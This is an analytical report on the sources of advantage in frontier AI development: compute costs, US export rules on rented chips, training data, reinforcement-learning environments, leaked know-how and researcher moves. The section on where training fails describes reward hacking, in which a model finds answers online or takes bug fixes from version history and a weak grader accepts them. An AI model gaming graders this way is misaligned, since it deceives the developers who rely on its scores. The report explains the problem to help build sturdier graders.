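Someone who steals a model's weights avoids paying for the final training run and for all the work that led up to it. The $480 million OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 was far less than the total cost of developing those models. But the thief gets no chips, so any experiments to find a better model have to run on the compute the thief already had.

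A follower can also avoid much of the search without stealing anything. Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that competitors can study a model's behaviour or train on its answers. Merely knowing that something is possible tells a follower where to look. Let *R* be the leader's research compute spending, *f* the share that went to final runs, and *q* the fraction of the other work that a follower has to repeat. At unchanged prices and methods, the follower pays

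[*f* + *q*(1 − *f*)] × *R*.

Based on OpenAI's 2024 figures, a follower that knew exactly what to do would pay $480 million. One that had to repeat a quarter of the other work would pay $1.6 billion, less than a third of the $5 billion OpenAI spent.

This weakens the claim that spending on search protects the leader, since the protection lasts only until others learn what the leader found. It also weakens the case for theft, because a thief who could have followed the leader this way without stealing saves $480 million or $1.6 billion, not $5 billion.

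A follower still has to afford the final training run. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the OpenAI estimate, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, which is more than MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on all their research compute in a year. Even with a perfect recipe, neither company could have trained that model until the cost fell.

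If followers skip part of the search, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute than of the leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies with wide margins of error are too few to settle the question. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much search a leader needs, because OpenAI spent over 20 times as much on work outside its final runs as Z.ai did.

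### Who has the compute

Five American developers have a large share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated in September how much each was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column compares this with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming that chips start working about three months after they are sold.

| Developer | Compute in H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
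|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

If chips take six months to start working, the world total drops to 12 million and the five have about half of it. Epoch AI judged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that their share was probably below half. Much of the rest runs other kinds of AI, such as social media recommendation systems, or serves smaller developers.

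The leaders' share is probably growing. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at OpenAI's rate while the total tripled every year, their share would reach 40% in about two and a half years. More recent data suggest that supply is growing more slowly than threefold a year. Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

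OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 is nearly $10 billion, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends as much in three or four days as MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research compute in a year.

Serving customers used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and accounted for roughly 40% of Anthropic's compute costs. The other half of OpenAI's compute is equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that a million could handle dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A developer with that much compute can test many ideas in parallel, while one with a few thousand chips has to choose which ideas to test.

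Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, sometimes from a competitor. Anthropic agreed this year to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another. The capacity to train a successor can therefore depend on contracts, which a supplier may end or a government may forbid.

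### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If compute limits who can build the next model, these controls should slow Chinese developers. They have been a weak test of this idea so far, because Chinese developers could also use smuggled chips and rent others abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the compute available to China, including remote access, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

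On 19 November 2026 the US government moved against renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, said that its new rule should prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the rule works:

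- **Who needs a licence.** Anyone supplying advanced chips needs one if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- **How much compute is significant.** The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
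- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already provide this much compute have 90 days to get a licence, which takes them to mid-February 2027.
- **Shipments to other countries.** Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence as well, with an exception for American companies.

A threshold of 760 H100s is far below the tens of thousands that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, so a Chinese developer could not train a frontier model at a single site that stayed under the threshold. It could try to spread the work across many unconnected data centres, but the chips in a large training run need to exchange data constantly.

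The same rule abolished an export control category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The change has little practical effect, because the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing the category. Still, American export policy now follows the capacity view on this point, with tighter control of chips and no separate category for weights.

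### Moonshot's expected delay

Moonshot AI expects the rule to affect it. A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who said the time between the company's major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to computing power overseas.

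If each major model took a fixed amount of compute to develop, a doubled interval between releases would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its usable compute from abroad. Its lag would also grow. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights. If Moonshot then published nothing for six months while the frontier kept moving, it would fall eight months behind. With a year between releases, it would fall 14 months behind, and its average lag would grow from five months to eight. Minor updates would reduce these figures, while a weaker model on release day would increase them.

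Such a delay would also keep a stolen American model valuable for longer, because the companies most likely to release an equal one for anyone to download are Chinese. Chip controls that slow these companies down therefore give a state without enough chips to train a frontier model more reason to steal one.

Moonshot's figure is a forecast from unnamed sources, and it assumes a complete loss of overseas compute, which licences might prevent. Z.ai's experience shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of chips. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, in November. One source told The Business Times that the release was delayed partly because American companies had improved their defences against distillation, and that the new rule could push it into 2027. So Z.ai was already late for another reason before the rule took effect.

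Larger companies are also reporting problems. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has delayed its next model and that Alibaba will train its next one on Chinese chips. Several companies changing their plans in one month is better evidence than one anonymous forecast, but it won't be clear until well into 2027 whether their models fall further behind.

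### Strong models from smaller budgets

The best argument against treating compute as decisive is that Chinese developers came so close to the frontier with so little of it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found Kimi K3 "very near the frontier at release" and second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of AI agents doing office work. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, had roughly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute.

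Developers outside both countries' leading companies can also train large models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its 688-billion-parameter model, which was tested in English and Korean, as competitive with strong open-weight models. Pre-training took about 70 days on 512 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, or about 860,000 chip-hours. Even at $7.19 per chip-hour, which The Business Times gives as the recent price of renting the newer B300, that would have cost only about $6 million.

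Some of the most striking figures cover only a small part of the work. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on compute for the reinforcement learning stage of R1, which excludes the model it started from and the research behind both. A training cost of $4.6 million circulated for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot co-founder Yang Zhilin said the figure was not official and that training costs are hard to quantify because so much goes on research and experiments, according to Deep News' *Yang Zhilin Responds* (2025). If Moonshot divided its research compute as Z.ai did, a final run of $4.6 million would imply a total of about $37 million.

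That would still be very little by American standards, but the low budgets show only that a capable follower can get near the frontier cheaply. None of these models was the first to reach a new level of general ability, and A.X K2's makers compare it with other open-weight models rather than the best closed ones. The followers may have spent less partly because the leaders had already paid for the search.

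A successful model increases its developer's need for chips. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it was short of compute. A company in that position has to choose between serving customers and developing its next model. Z.ai hardly faced this choice in early 2025, when serving customers took only about 5% of its compute spending.

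Chinese chips could eventually loosen the limit. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some training. But Wei Sun, a Counterpoint Research analyst quoted in EconoTimes, thinks that domestic chips can handle some inference while frontier training still needs the most advanced processors.

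Supply is the more immediate problem. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, limits Huawei's production. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Even as memory supply improves, Epoch AI expects each Huawei chip to remain three to four years behind NVIDIA's through 2030. A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips this winter therefore can't replace most of them within China in time for its next model.

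## Training data and reinforcement-learning infrastructure

Besides chips, training a frontier model requires trillions of tokens of text and, increasingly, large numbers of tasks that software can score. It also requires a system that runs the model on those tasks thousands of times in parallel. None of this is in the weights file. But data, tasks and training code are files too, and outside companies sell some of them to several developers, so a rival may find them easier to get than a large stock of chips.

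### Collecting, filtering and generating data

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot model pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to Ord, the indexed web holds about 30 times as many tokens as a GPT-4-level model uses in training, but a lack of high-quality tokens seems to limit performance. Court documents show that Meta's Llama 3 team decided to train on LibGen, an illegal Russian library of copyrighted books, because it couldn't reach GPT-4's level otherwise.

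A developer can improve its training data by having a model rate each document and discarding the weaker ones. It can also add synthetic data. This works best in mathematics and programming, where the developer can generate many proofs or programs and keep only those that pass a check. For essays, Ord suggests having a model write many drafts, edit them over several rounds and select the best, but this selection depends on a model's judgement.

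Much of the best text for training belongs to someone. OpenAI told the British government that training modern AI without copyrighted material would be "impossible", and Grogan notes that courts in several countries are still considering whether training on such material is legal. Developers can avoid the legal risk by licensing material or buying it outright. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say they believe buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their private code.

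Customers supply another kind of training data when they use a product. Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, have used records of how people use their products to train competitive models without a leading laboratory's resources. Google can observe how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets. Someone who copies a model's weights gets whatever the model has already learned from such records, but doesn't get the new records that customers keep producing.

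### Whether pre-training data was ever a barrier

Grogan argues that the leading developers' advantage in pre-training data was "largely illusory". Most of the data is web pages, digitised books and program code that any team can collect if it is willing to do the processing. Grogan places any lasting data advantage in fine-tuning and in what companies learn from customers. Kourabi and Patel likewise write that everyone had access to the same pre-training data.

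The LibGen case supports this view. The message in the court documents also cited word of mouth that OpenAI and Mistral were using the library. If so, several competitors had the same scarce text, and the main obstacle for anyone else was legal.

Two developers can start from the same web and build very different training sets, since each uses only a small part of it. Moonshot reports that training Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training Kimi K2, and attributes the gain to changes in the model's design and to refined training and data recipes. The report's summary gives no separate figure for data, so the gain from better data selection could be large or small. Data recipes can also spread to other developers, as when Ai2 published the complete training datasets for Olmo 3.

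Grogan is therefore probably right that pre-training text keeps out beginners but not companies already near the frontier. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, because developers can't collect most of the necessary tasks from the web and have to make them or pay someone else to.

### One training cycle

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build reinforcement-learning environments. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program or another model that scores the result. A replica of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one task.

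Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The steps below draw on *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, and *MintAct* (2026), which describes a training system for agents that use websites and apps.

1. **Set-up.** The system starts 64 sandboxes, isolated environments that each contain the same faulty program.
2. **Attempts.** Inference servers run the current model in every sandbox, where it reads files, edits code and runs commands. Researchers call each attempt a rollout. *Li²SAO* limits a rollout to 300 turns and one hour.
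3. **Grading.** The grader runs the program's tests. A rollout scores 1 if the bug is gone and everything else still works, and 0 otherwise.
4. **Comparison.** The system compares each score with the rest of the group.
5. **Update.** Other chips, running software called the trainer, adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the successful rollouts.
6. **Synchronisation.** The system copies the new weights to the inference servers, and the cycle starts again.

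For the comparison, many developers use a method called GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1. It gives rollout *i* an advantage of

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ,

where *r*ᵢ is its score, *r̄* is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation. If 4 of the 64 rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards the rare successes and slightly away from the failures.

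Most of the model's work in this cycle is inference. SemiAnalysis calls reinforcement learning "inference heavy" because the model has to generate many answers to every question before it can be trained on them.

### Where the cycle fails

A weak grader can train a model to cheat. The model may find the answer online or, in a coding task, find the bug fix in the program's version history. If the grader accepts the result, training makes this behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such "reward hacking" as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of revision. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi published for its model MiMo v2.6 leaked information through their version logs.

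Slow rollouts waste chip time. If 63 rollouts take ten minutes and one takes an hour, a system that waits for all 64 leaves most of its inference capacity idle for 50 minutes. Asynchronous systems avoid this by training on finished rollouts while others continue. One of them, AReaL, trained models up to 2.77 times as fast, according to a summary in *Relax* (2026). But some rollouts then come from older weights, so the model is trained on choices it might no longer make. Inference and training software can also calculate slightly different results from identical weights, according to *MintAct*.

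Tasks also wear out. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout gets the same score. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* rollouts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 64 rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 73% for a task with a pass rate of 2% and 86% for one with a pass rate of 3%. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%. One said that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. As a model improves, tasks therefore become too easy to be useful for training, although it can also begin to solve some that were once impossible.

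### What environments and expert data cost

Prices vary widely. The figures below come from Barber and Denain, who took the price of a simple website from SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Replica of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with an environment company | often six or seven figures a quarter |
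| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas, which at $20,000 each would cost several million dollars. Total budgets are much larger. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. ForkLog, a news site, reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. A billion dollars would pay for a million tasks at $1,000 each.

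The compute for using a task may cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480.

With five uses across experiments and final runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in convincing developers that expensive tasks are worth the price. An estimate discussed on Redwood Research's blog put the compute for a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, but one reader replied that this was 10 to 100 times too low. The disagreement is mostly about the length and number of rollouts.

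Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Even a billion-dollar budget for environments is small by comparison. A well-funded company can afford the tasks, but it may not be able to get enough good ones in time.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods would produce a model about as good as one that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the old ones.

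The article cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute after eight months, assuming the latter stayed the same. That growth couldn't continue for long, because each further increase would multiply the cost of the whole training run. Epoch AI also thought that a shortage of good environments might slow it.

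Estimates for several 2025 models are much lower than half. Kourabi and Patel put Alibaba's post-training compute for its Qwen models at about 5% of pre-training compute, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro at less than that. DeepSeek's reported costs for R1's reinforcement learning stage and for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, give a similar ratio. These figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

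OpenAI relied on post-training more heavily. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone produced OpenAI's gains for 18 months. Someone who had copied that base model in 2024 would have had the starting point for all these successors. To turn it into GPT-5, they would also have needed the tasks, graders, compute and know-how that OpenAI used to train it further.

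### What Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek disclose

The three Chinese developers have published much about their methods. In 2025, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 in real and simulated environments, after building a pipeline that generated examples of agents using tools. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on text and images together and a system that divides a task among agents working in parallel. According to Kourabi and Patel, Moonshot's infrastructure can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* lists microVMs (lightweight virtual computers) among the main parts of that model's engineering.

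Z.ai's report *GLM-5* (2026) describes its training software, slime, which handles reasoning problems, long agent tasks and several other kinds of training. Its inference servers accept ordinary web requests, so researchers can connect outside agent software without rewriting the trainer. *Li²SAO* uses a modified version of slime. The original cut off an answer in progress when new weights arrived, but the modified version lets a long rollout continue and use the new weights from its next step.

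DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train V3.2, according to Kourabi and Patel. The public project SWE-rebench shows how to build such a collection automatically. It started with 450,000 proposed code changes and had a language model work out how to install each program. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed afterwards and no other test broke. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes.

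Publication has helped make these methods widely available. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, reports that the 375-billion-parameter version came close to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on one test of tool use. It was weaker at web browsing, and neither of those two models was its developer's best by then, but a team outside the leading companies could evidently train a capable agent.

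### Buying data across borders

Reports conflict on how much RL data Chinese developers buy. Lambert (2026), who visited Moonshot, Z.ai and several others, found that they preferred to build it themselves. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes, attributes this to the poor quality of the data for sale. But Kourabi and Patel believe that the American company Surge has sold RL environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a large part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

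Newer reporting makes it more likely that the trade is substantial. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The figure covers all kinds of data labelling, and Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk separately reviewed data indicating that the American company Mercor had sold coding environments to Alibaba. A developer may well buy standard tasks and build the rest.

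Mercor reports that training an open-weight Qwen model on 1,928 such tasks raised the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16% to 27%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Mercor sells these tasks and ran the test itself, but the result suggests that a modest purchase can noticeably improve a model at a particular kind of work.

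*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government restricts chips but ignores data companies, and should use existing law to stop these companies from selling to Chinese developers. A ban might slow Chinese developers for a while, but its effect would probably be less lasting than that of chip controls, because the developers already make many tasks themselves and Chinese investors are trying to set up domestic suppliers.

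### How long each part lasts

Secret training assets do not always stay useful longer than public ones. Training software that anyone can download can be useful for many generations of models, while a secret training task may be worthless to its owner within months.

| Part | How long it stays useful | Use for the next model | How a rival could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text and books | Years, with regular additions | High | Collect it |
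| Filtered and generated text | Until better filters or models exist | High | Repeat the work or use published datasets |
| User data | While it reflects what customers do | High | Attract users |
| Replicas of apps and websites | Until the real product changes | High | Buy or build them |
| Tasks | Until the model usually solves them | Lower for each better model | Often buy them from the same company |
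| Graders | Until a model finds a loophole | High, after repairs | Buy them with the tasks |
| Training software | Until models or chips change greatly | High | Adapt published code |

Kourabi and Patel note that developers buy website replicas once and reuse them for later models. Developers also keep records of earlier rollouts for other stages of training. A task that has become too easy for reinforcement learning can therefore still supply worked examples.

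A task that the leader's model solves 70% of the time may also suit a follower, whose weaker model might solve it 5% of the time, which is about right for training. If a vendor resells old tasks, followers can buy them just when they need them. The Information doubts that environment start-ups have any lasting protection against competitors, though Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that investors valued one of them, Fleet, at $750 million.

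Exclusive contracts can delay this. Their higher price doesn't necessarily reflect strategic value, because a vendor that could sell a task to four or five developers has to charge a single customer about four or five times as much to earn the same. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and wants their products to become cheap and interchangeable, which would also help its rivals.

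Working with so many suppliers makes secrets harder to keep. RAND favoured guarding weights partly because few people need to read the whole file, but vendors, their contractors and several of the developer's own teams all handle tasks. A break-in at one vendor could expose material it had made for several developers. Barber and Denain heard that developers have been bringing more of this work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

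Unlike an ordinary follower, someone who copies the leader's newest model needs new, harder tasks to improve it by reinforcement learning, because the model can already solve many of the tasks that suit weaker models. Stealing the leader's current tasks as well would help only until the model had learned most of them. After that, the thief would need people who can keep making more. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work.

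## Research teams, know-how and how easily they leak

A developer that has chips, data and training software still needs people who know how to use them together. These people choose which ideas to test, notice when a training run is going wrong and remember what failed last time. Their knowledge is central to the case that power lies in training capacity, because it can improve one model after another. It is also the part of that capacity that competitors can acquire most easily, by talking to these people or hiring them.

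### What RAND means by an algorithmic insight

Algorithmic insights are the know-how behind better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude weights, raw data, compute and general public knowledge from the term, and sort insights by the stage at which developers use them.

| Stage | Examples | What an outsider could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The transformer, the design behind most current language models; rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more data; ways of cleaning data | A better base model for the same compute |
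| Post-training | Reinforcement learning from human feedback; cheap fine-tuning that adjusts only a few added weights | A large improvement at low cost, even to a public model |
| Inference | Storing weights less precisely; having a small model guess tokens for a large one to check; software that lets a model use tools | Cheaper or better answers without retraining |

Some insights fit in a few sentences, while others, such as a complete training system, take tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. The idea behind the transformer, for example, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

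They also distinguish insights by shelf life, which depends on how soon a better technique replaces the insight and how soon somebody else discovers it. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years. If *T*₁ is the time until replacement and *T*₂ the time until a rival makes the same discovery, the exclusive advantage lasts

*S* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂).

If an insight stays secret for *S* months, a developer that produces a major model every *G* months can use it exclusively in about *S*/*G* models. At Moonshot, which produces a major model every six months, a secret that lasts two years improves about four models, while a secret that lasts four months improves at most one.

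This qualifies RAND's argument that insights, unlike weights, help with several generations of models. The argument holds when a well-equipped developer has long-lived secrets. If rivals will discover an insight within months anyway, stealing it gives a head start on one model, as stealing weights does, but the thief of an insight still has to train the model.

### The workshop behind the RAND report

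RAND's evidence comes mainly from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, and ten more contributed separately. RAND also interviewed eight experts individually and reviewed the literature. The experts judged which attackers, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state spending up to $1 billion, could obtain insights, and how well various defences would work.

The group knew much more about security than about building AI. RAND lists eight participants under security engineering or security leadership, one under AI research and one under AI safety. They were suitable people to ask how secrets leak. They overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spying were among the main risks, but disagreed about whether the strictest defences were worth the damage to productivity.

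The workshop is a weaker basis for judging what a stolen secret is worth, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to measure. Their view that some insights are more valuable than any single model rests on reasoning and examples. One example is DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 rivalled leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. That shows how much compute good methods can save, but not how much a less capable developer would gain by stealing them.

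### Aschenbrenner's claim that secrets come first

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner went further, arguing in his essay series Situational Awareness that companies needed to protect their algorithmic secrets from foreign states years before they needed equally strong protection for weights. He reasoned that the most dangerous weights did not exist yet, and that stealing GPT-4 without the methods used to train it would not have helped China much. But American companies were already developing the methods they would use to train much more powerful models, particularly reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data. Aschenbrenner predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

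Aschenbrenner thought that these secrets could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. The estimate combines two assumptions: that better methods improve efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that American companies would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. A lead of *t* years in methods is then worth a factor of

10^(0.5*t*)

in compute, which is 10 for a two-year lead and 100 for a four-year lead.

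The methods reached China sooner than Aschenbrenner had predicted. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 and explained how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. There is no public proof that DeepSeek relied on espionage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI may therefore have revealed the main idea by selling a model that used it.

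The lead of several years did not appear either. The best open-weight models have been three to four months behind on general ability. By Aschenbrenner's formula, a four-month lead in methods is worth a factor of only about 1.5. This is a rough guide, because the lag also reflects differences in compute. A follower four months behind with far fewer chips may know as much about efficient training as the leader.

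The claim about timing has held up better. What OpenAI knew about reinforcement learning in 2024 shaped its models for years, while few people today would have much use for the original GPT-4. But some weights from that time were still valuable later to those who had them and knew the right methods, as GPT-4o's base model was to OpenAI.

### One kilobyte and two terabytes

The main difficulty for the capacity view is that knowledge of how to build models may be harder to protect than the models themselves. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) counts secrets as secure if an attacker can't get more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most important kilobytes of information from the past month. One kilobyte is about 160 words, while a frontier model's weights take up about 2 terabytes.

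These figures give a ratio of two billion, though Dean describes the difference as about a millionfold. A millionfold difference is about right for a larger secret, such as a training system of 50,000 lines. At 40 characters a line, the system would take up 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of the weights.

People can also carry know-how in their heads. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading company have broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. If each of *n* employees independently has a probability *p* of passing secrets to a foreign state, the chance that nobody does is

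(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Dean assumes about 0.5% of employees with access are compromised, a rate roughly based on spies in the Manhattan Project. The table shows what that rate would imply.

| Employees with access | Expected number leaking | Chance that nobody leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 200 | 1 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 78% |

Nobody outside the intelligence services knows the real rate, and one wartime project is weak evidence for it. But the calculation shows why limiting access helps so much. Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people at a company needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, even if many more needed the general idea.

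Limiting access to know-how, however, makes it harder to use, because researchers have to discuss it. At RAND's highest security level, teams working on different secrets would use separate shielded buildings and could not work remotely. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' illustration, a researcher who needs a result from another team doesn't know who is on that team and receives only a cleaned-up summary. A company that went this far would probably slow its own research.

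Aschenbrenner offers trading firms as evidence that secrecy can work without such measures. Some of their employees say they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their edge. The comparison is only partly convincing because AI companies, unlike trading firms, sell a product that can reveal their methods. Competitors can buy access to the models and study how they behave.

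The public record also suggests know-how is the easier target. There appears to be no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, but Aschenbrenner mentions a Chinese national whom US authorities arrested in 2024 over the theft of AI code from Google.

A secret written down in 160 words can be enough for a researcher who already runs large training jobs and has been stuck on the same problem. Someone without that background would need a much longer explanation, and probably help. Secrets also go out of date, so a thief who wants to keep up needs a steady supply of new ones. A well-placed informant who stays in the job can provide them, which potentially makes that person more useful than a single copy of the weights.

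Leaked know-how does not give anyone more chips, so the developers with the most compute would keep an advantage even if everyone knew the same methods. The ease of leaks therefore counts strongly against the idea that power lies in secret knowledge, but much less against the idea that it lies in training capacity as a whole.

### Researchers who change employers

Much know-how moves legally, when researchers change employers. In mid-2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other competitors for its new Superintelligence Labs. In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). The next month Google lost two senior researchers within a week, according to Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on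 the Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

Some people work for several competitors in a short time. Luke Metz returned to OpenAI early in 2026 after working at the start-up Thinking Machines, and had moved to Meta by August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

Shazeer's career shows what companies will pay for such people. In 2024, Google spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that licensed technology from his start-up, Character.AI, and brought him and part of the team back to Google, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). That is more than five times OpenAI's estimated spending on final training runs that year. The price also covered the licence and the other staff, so it overstates the value of one researcher. Google couldn't keep Shazeer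 the way it could keep a file, and less than two years later he left to lead research on model architecture at OpenAI.

When a researcher changes jobs, the new employer gains knowledge that the old one mostly keeps, because former colleagues and company records remain. The old employer does lose the researcher's judgement and future ideas. Confidentiality agreements may forbid the researcher to pass on documents or trade secrets, but the researcher still remembers which approaches failed, and that knowledge can save a competitor months of experiments.

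Google's results after June suggest that a strong organisation can lose famous people without an immediate collapse. By October its Gemini 4 Argon had matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Much of the work on that model was probably finished before Shazeer and Jumper left, so any damage may show up only in later models. A steady loss of staff could be more serious. The Business Index's newsletter article *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of researchers leaving Google DeepMind now join Anthropic, but this doesn't indicate how much of DeepMind's staff has left.

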